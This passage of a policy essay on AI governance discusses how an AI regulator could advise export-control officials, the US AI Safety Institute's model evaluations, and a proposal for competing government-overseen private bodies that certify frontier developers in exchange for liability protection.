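Governments could also create a regulator with powers over AI developers and a duty to advise officials who handle AI under other laws. Export control under Section 1758 is a good test of the advisory role because the agencies that fund new research often took no part in it, according to Pelter. An AI regulator could have warned the Bureau of Industry and Security before January 2020 that its definition of satellite-imagery software was unclear. It might also have drawn officials' attention to AI chips before 2022.

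Better advice would not have persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree or given export officials power over models that stay in the United States. The regulator would need its own power to require tests of those models. The United States moved partway toward this in 2023 by creating an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security. But Caputo writes that the institute mostly evaluated models in partnership with their developers.

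A single regulator can also be slow, or grow too close to the companies it supervises. Ball therefore proposes several private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, that would compete to certify frontier developers. Membership would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This gives developers a reason to accept supervision, though one with dangerous models and few customers would have little to gain from joining.
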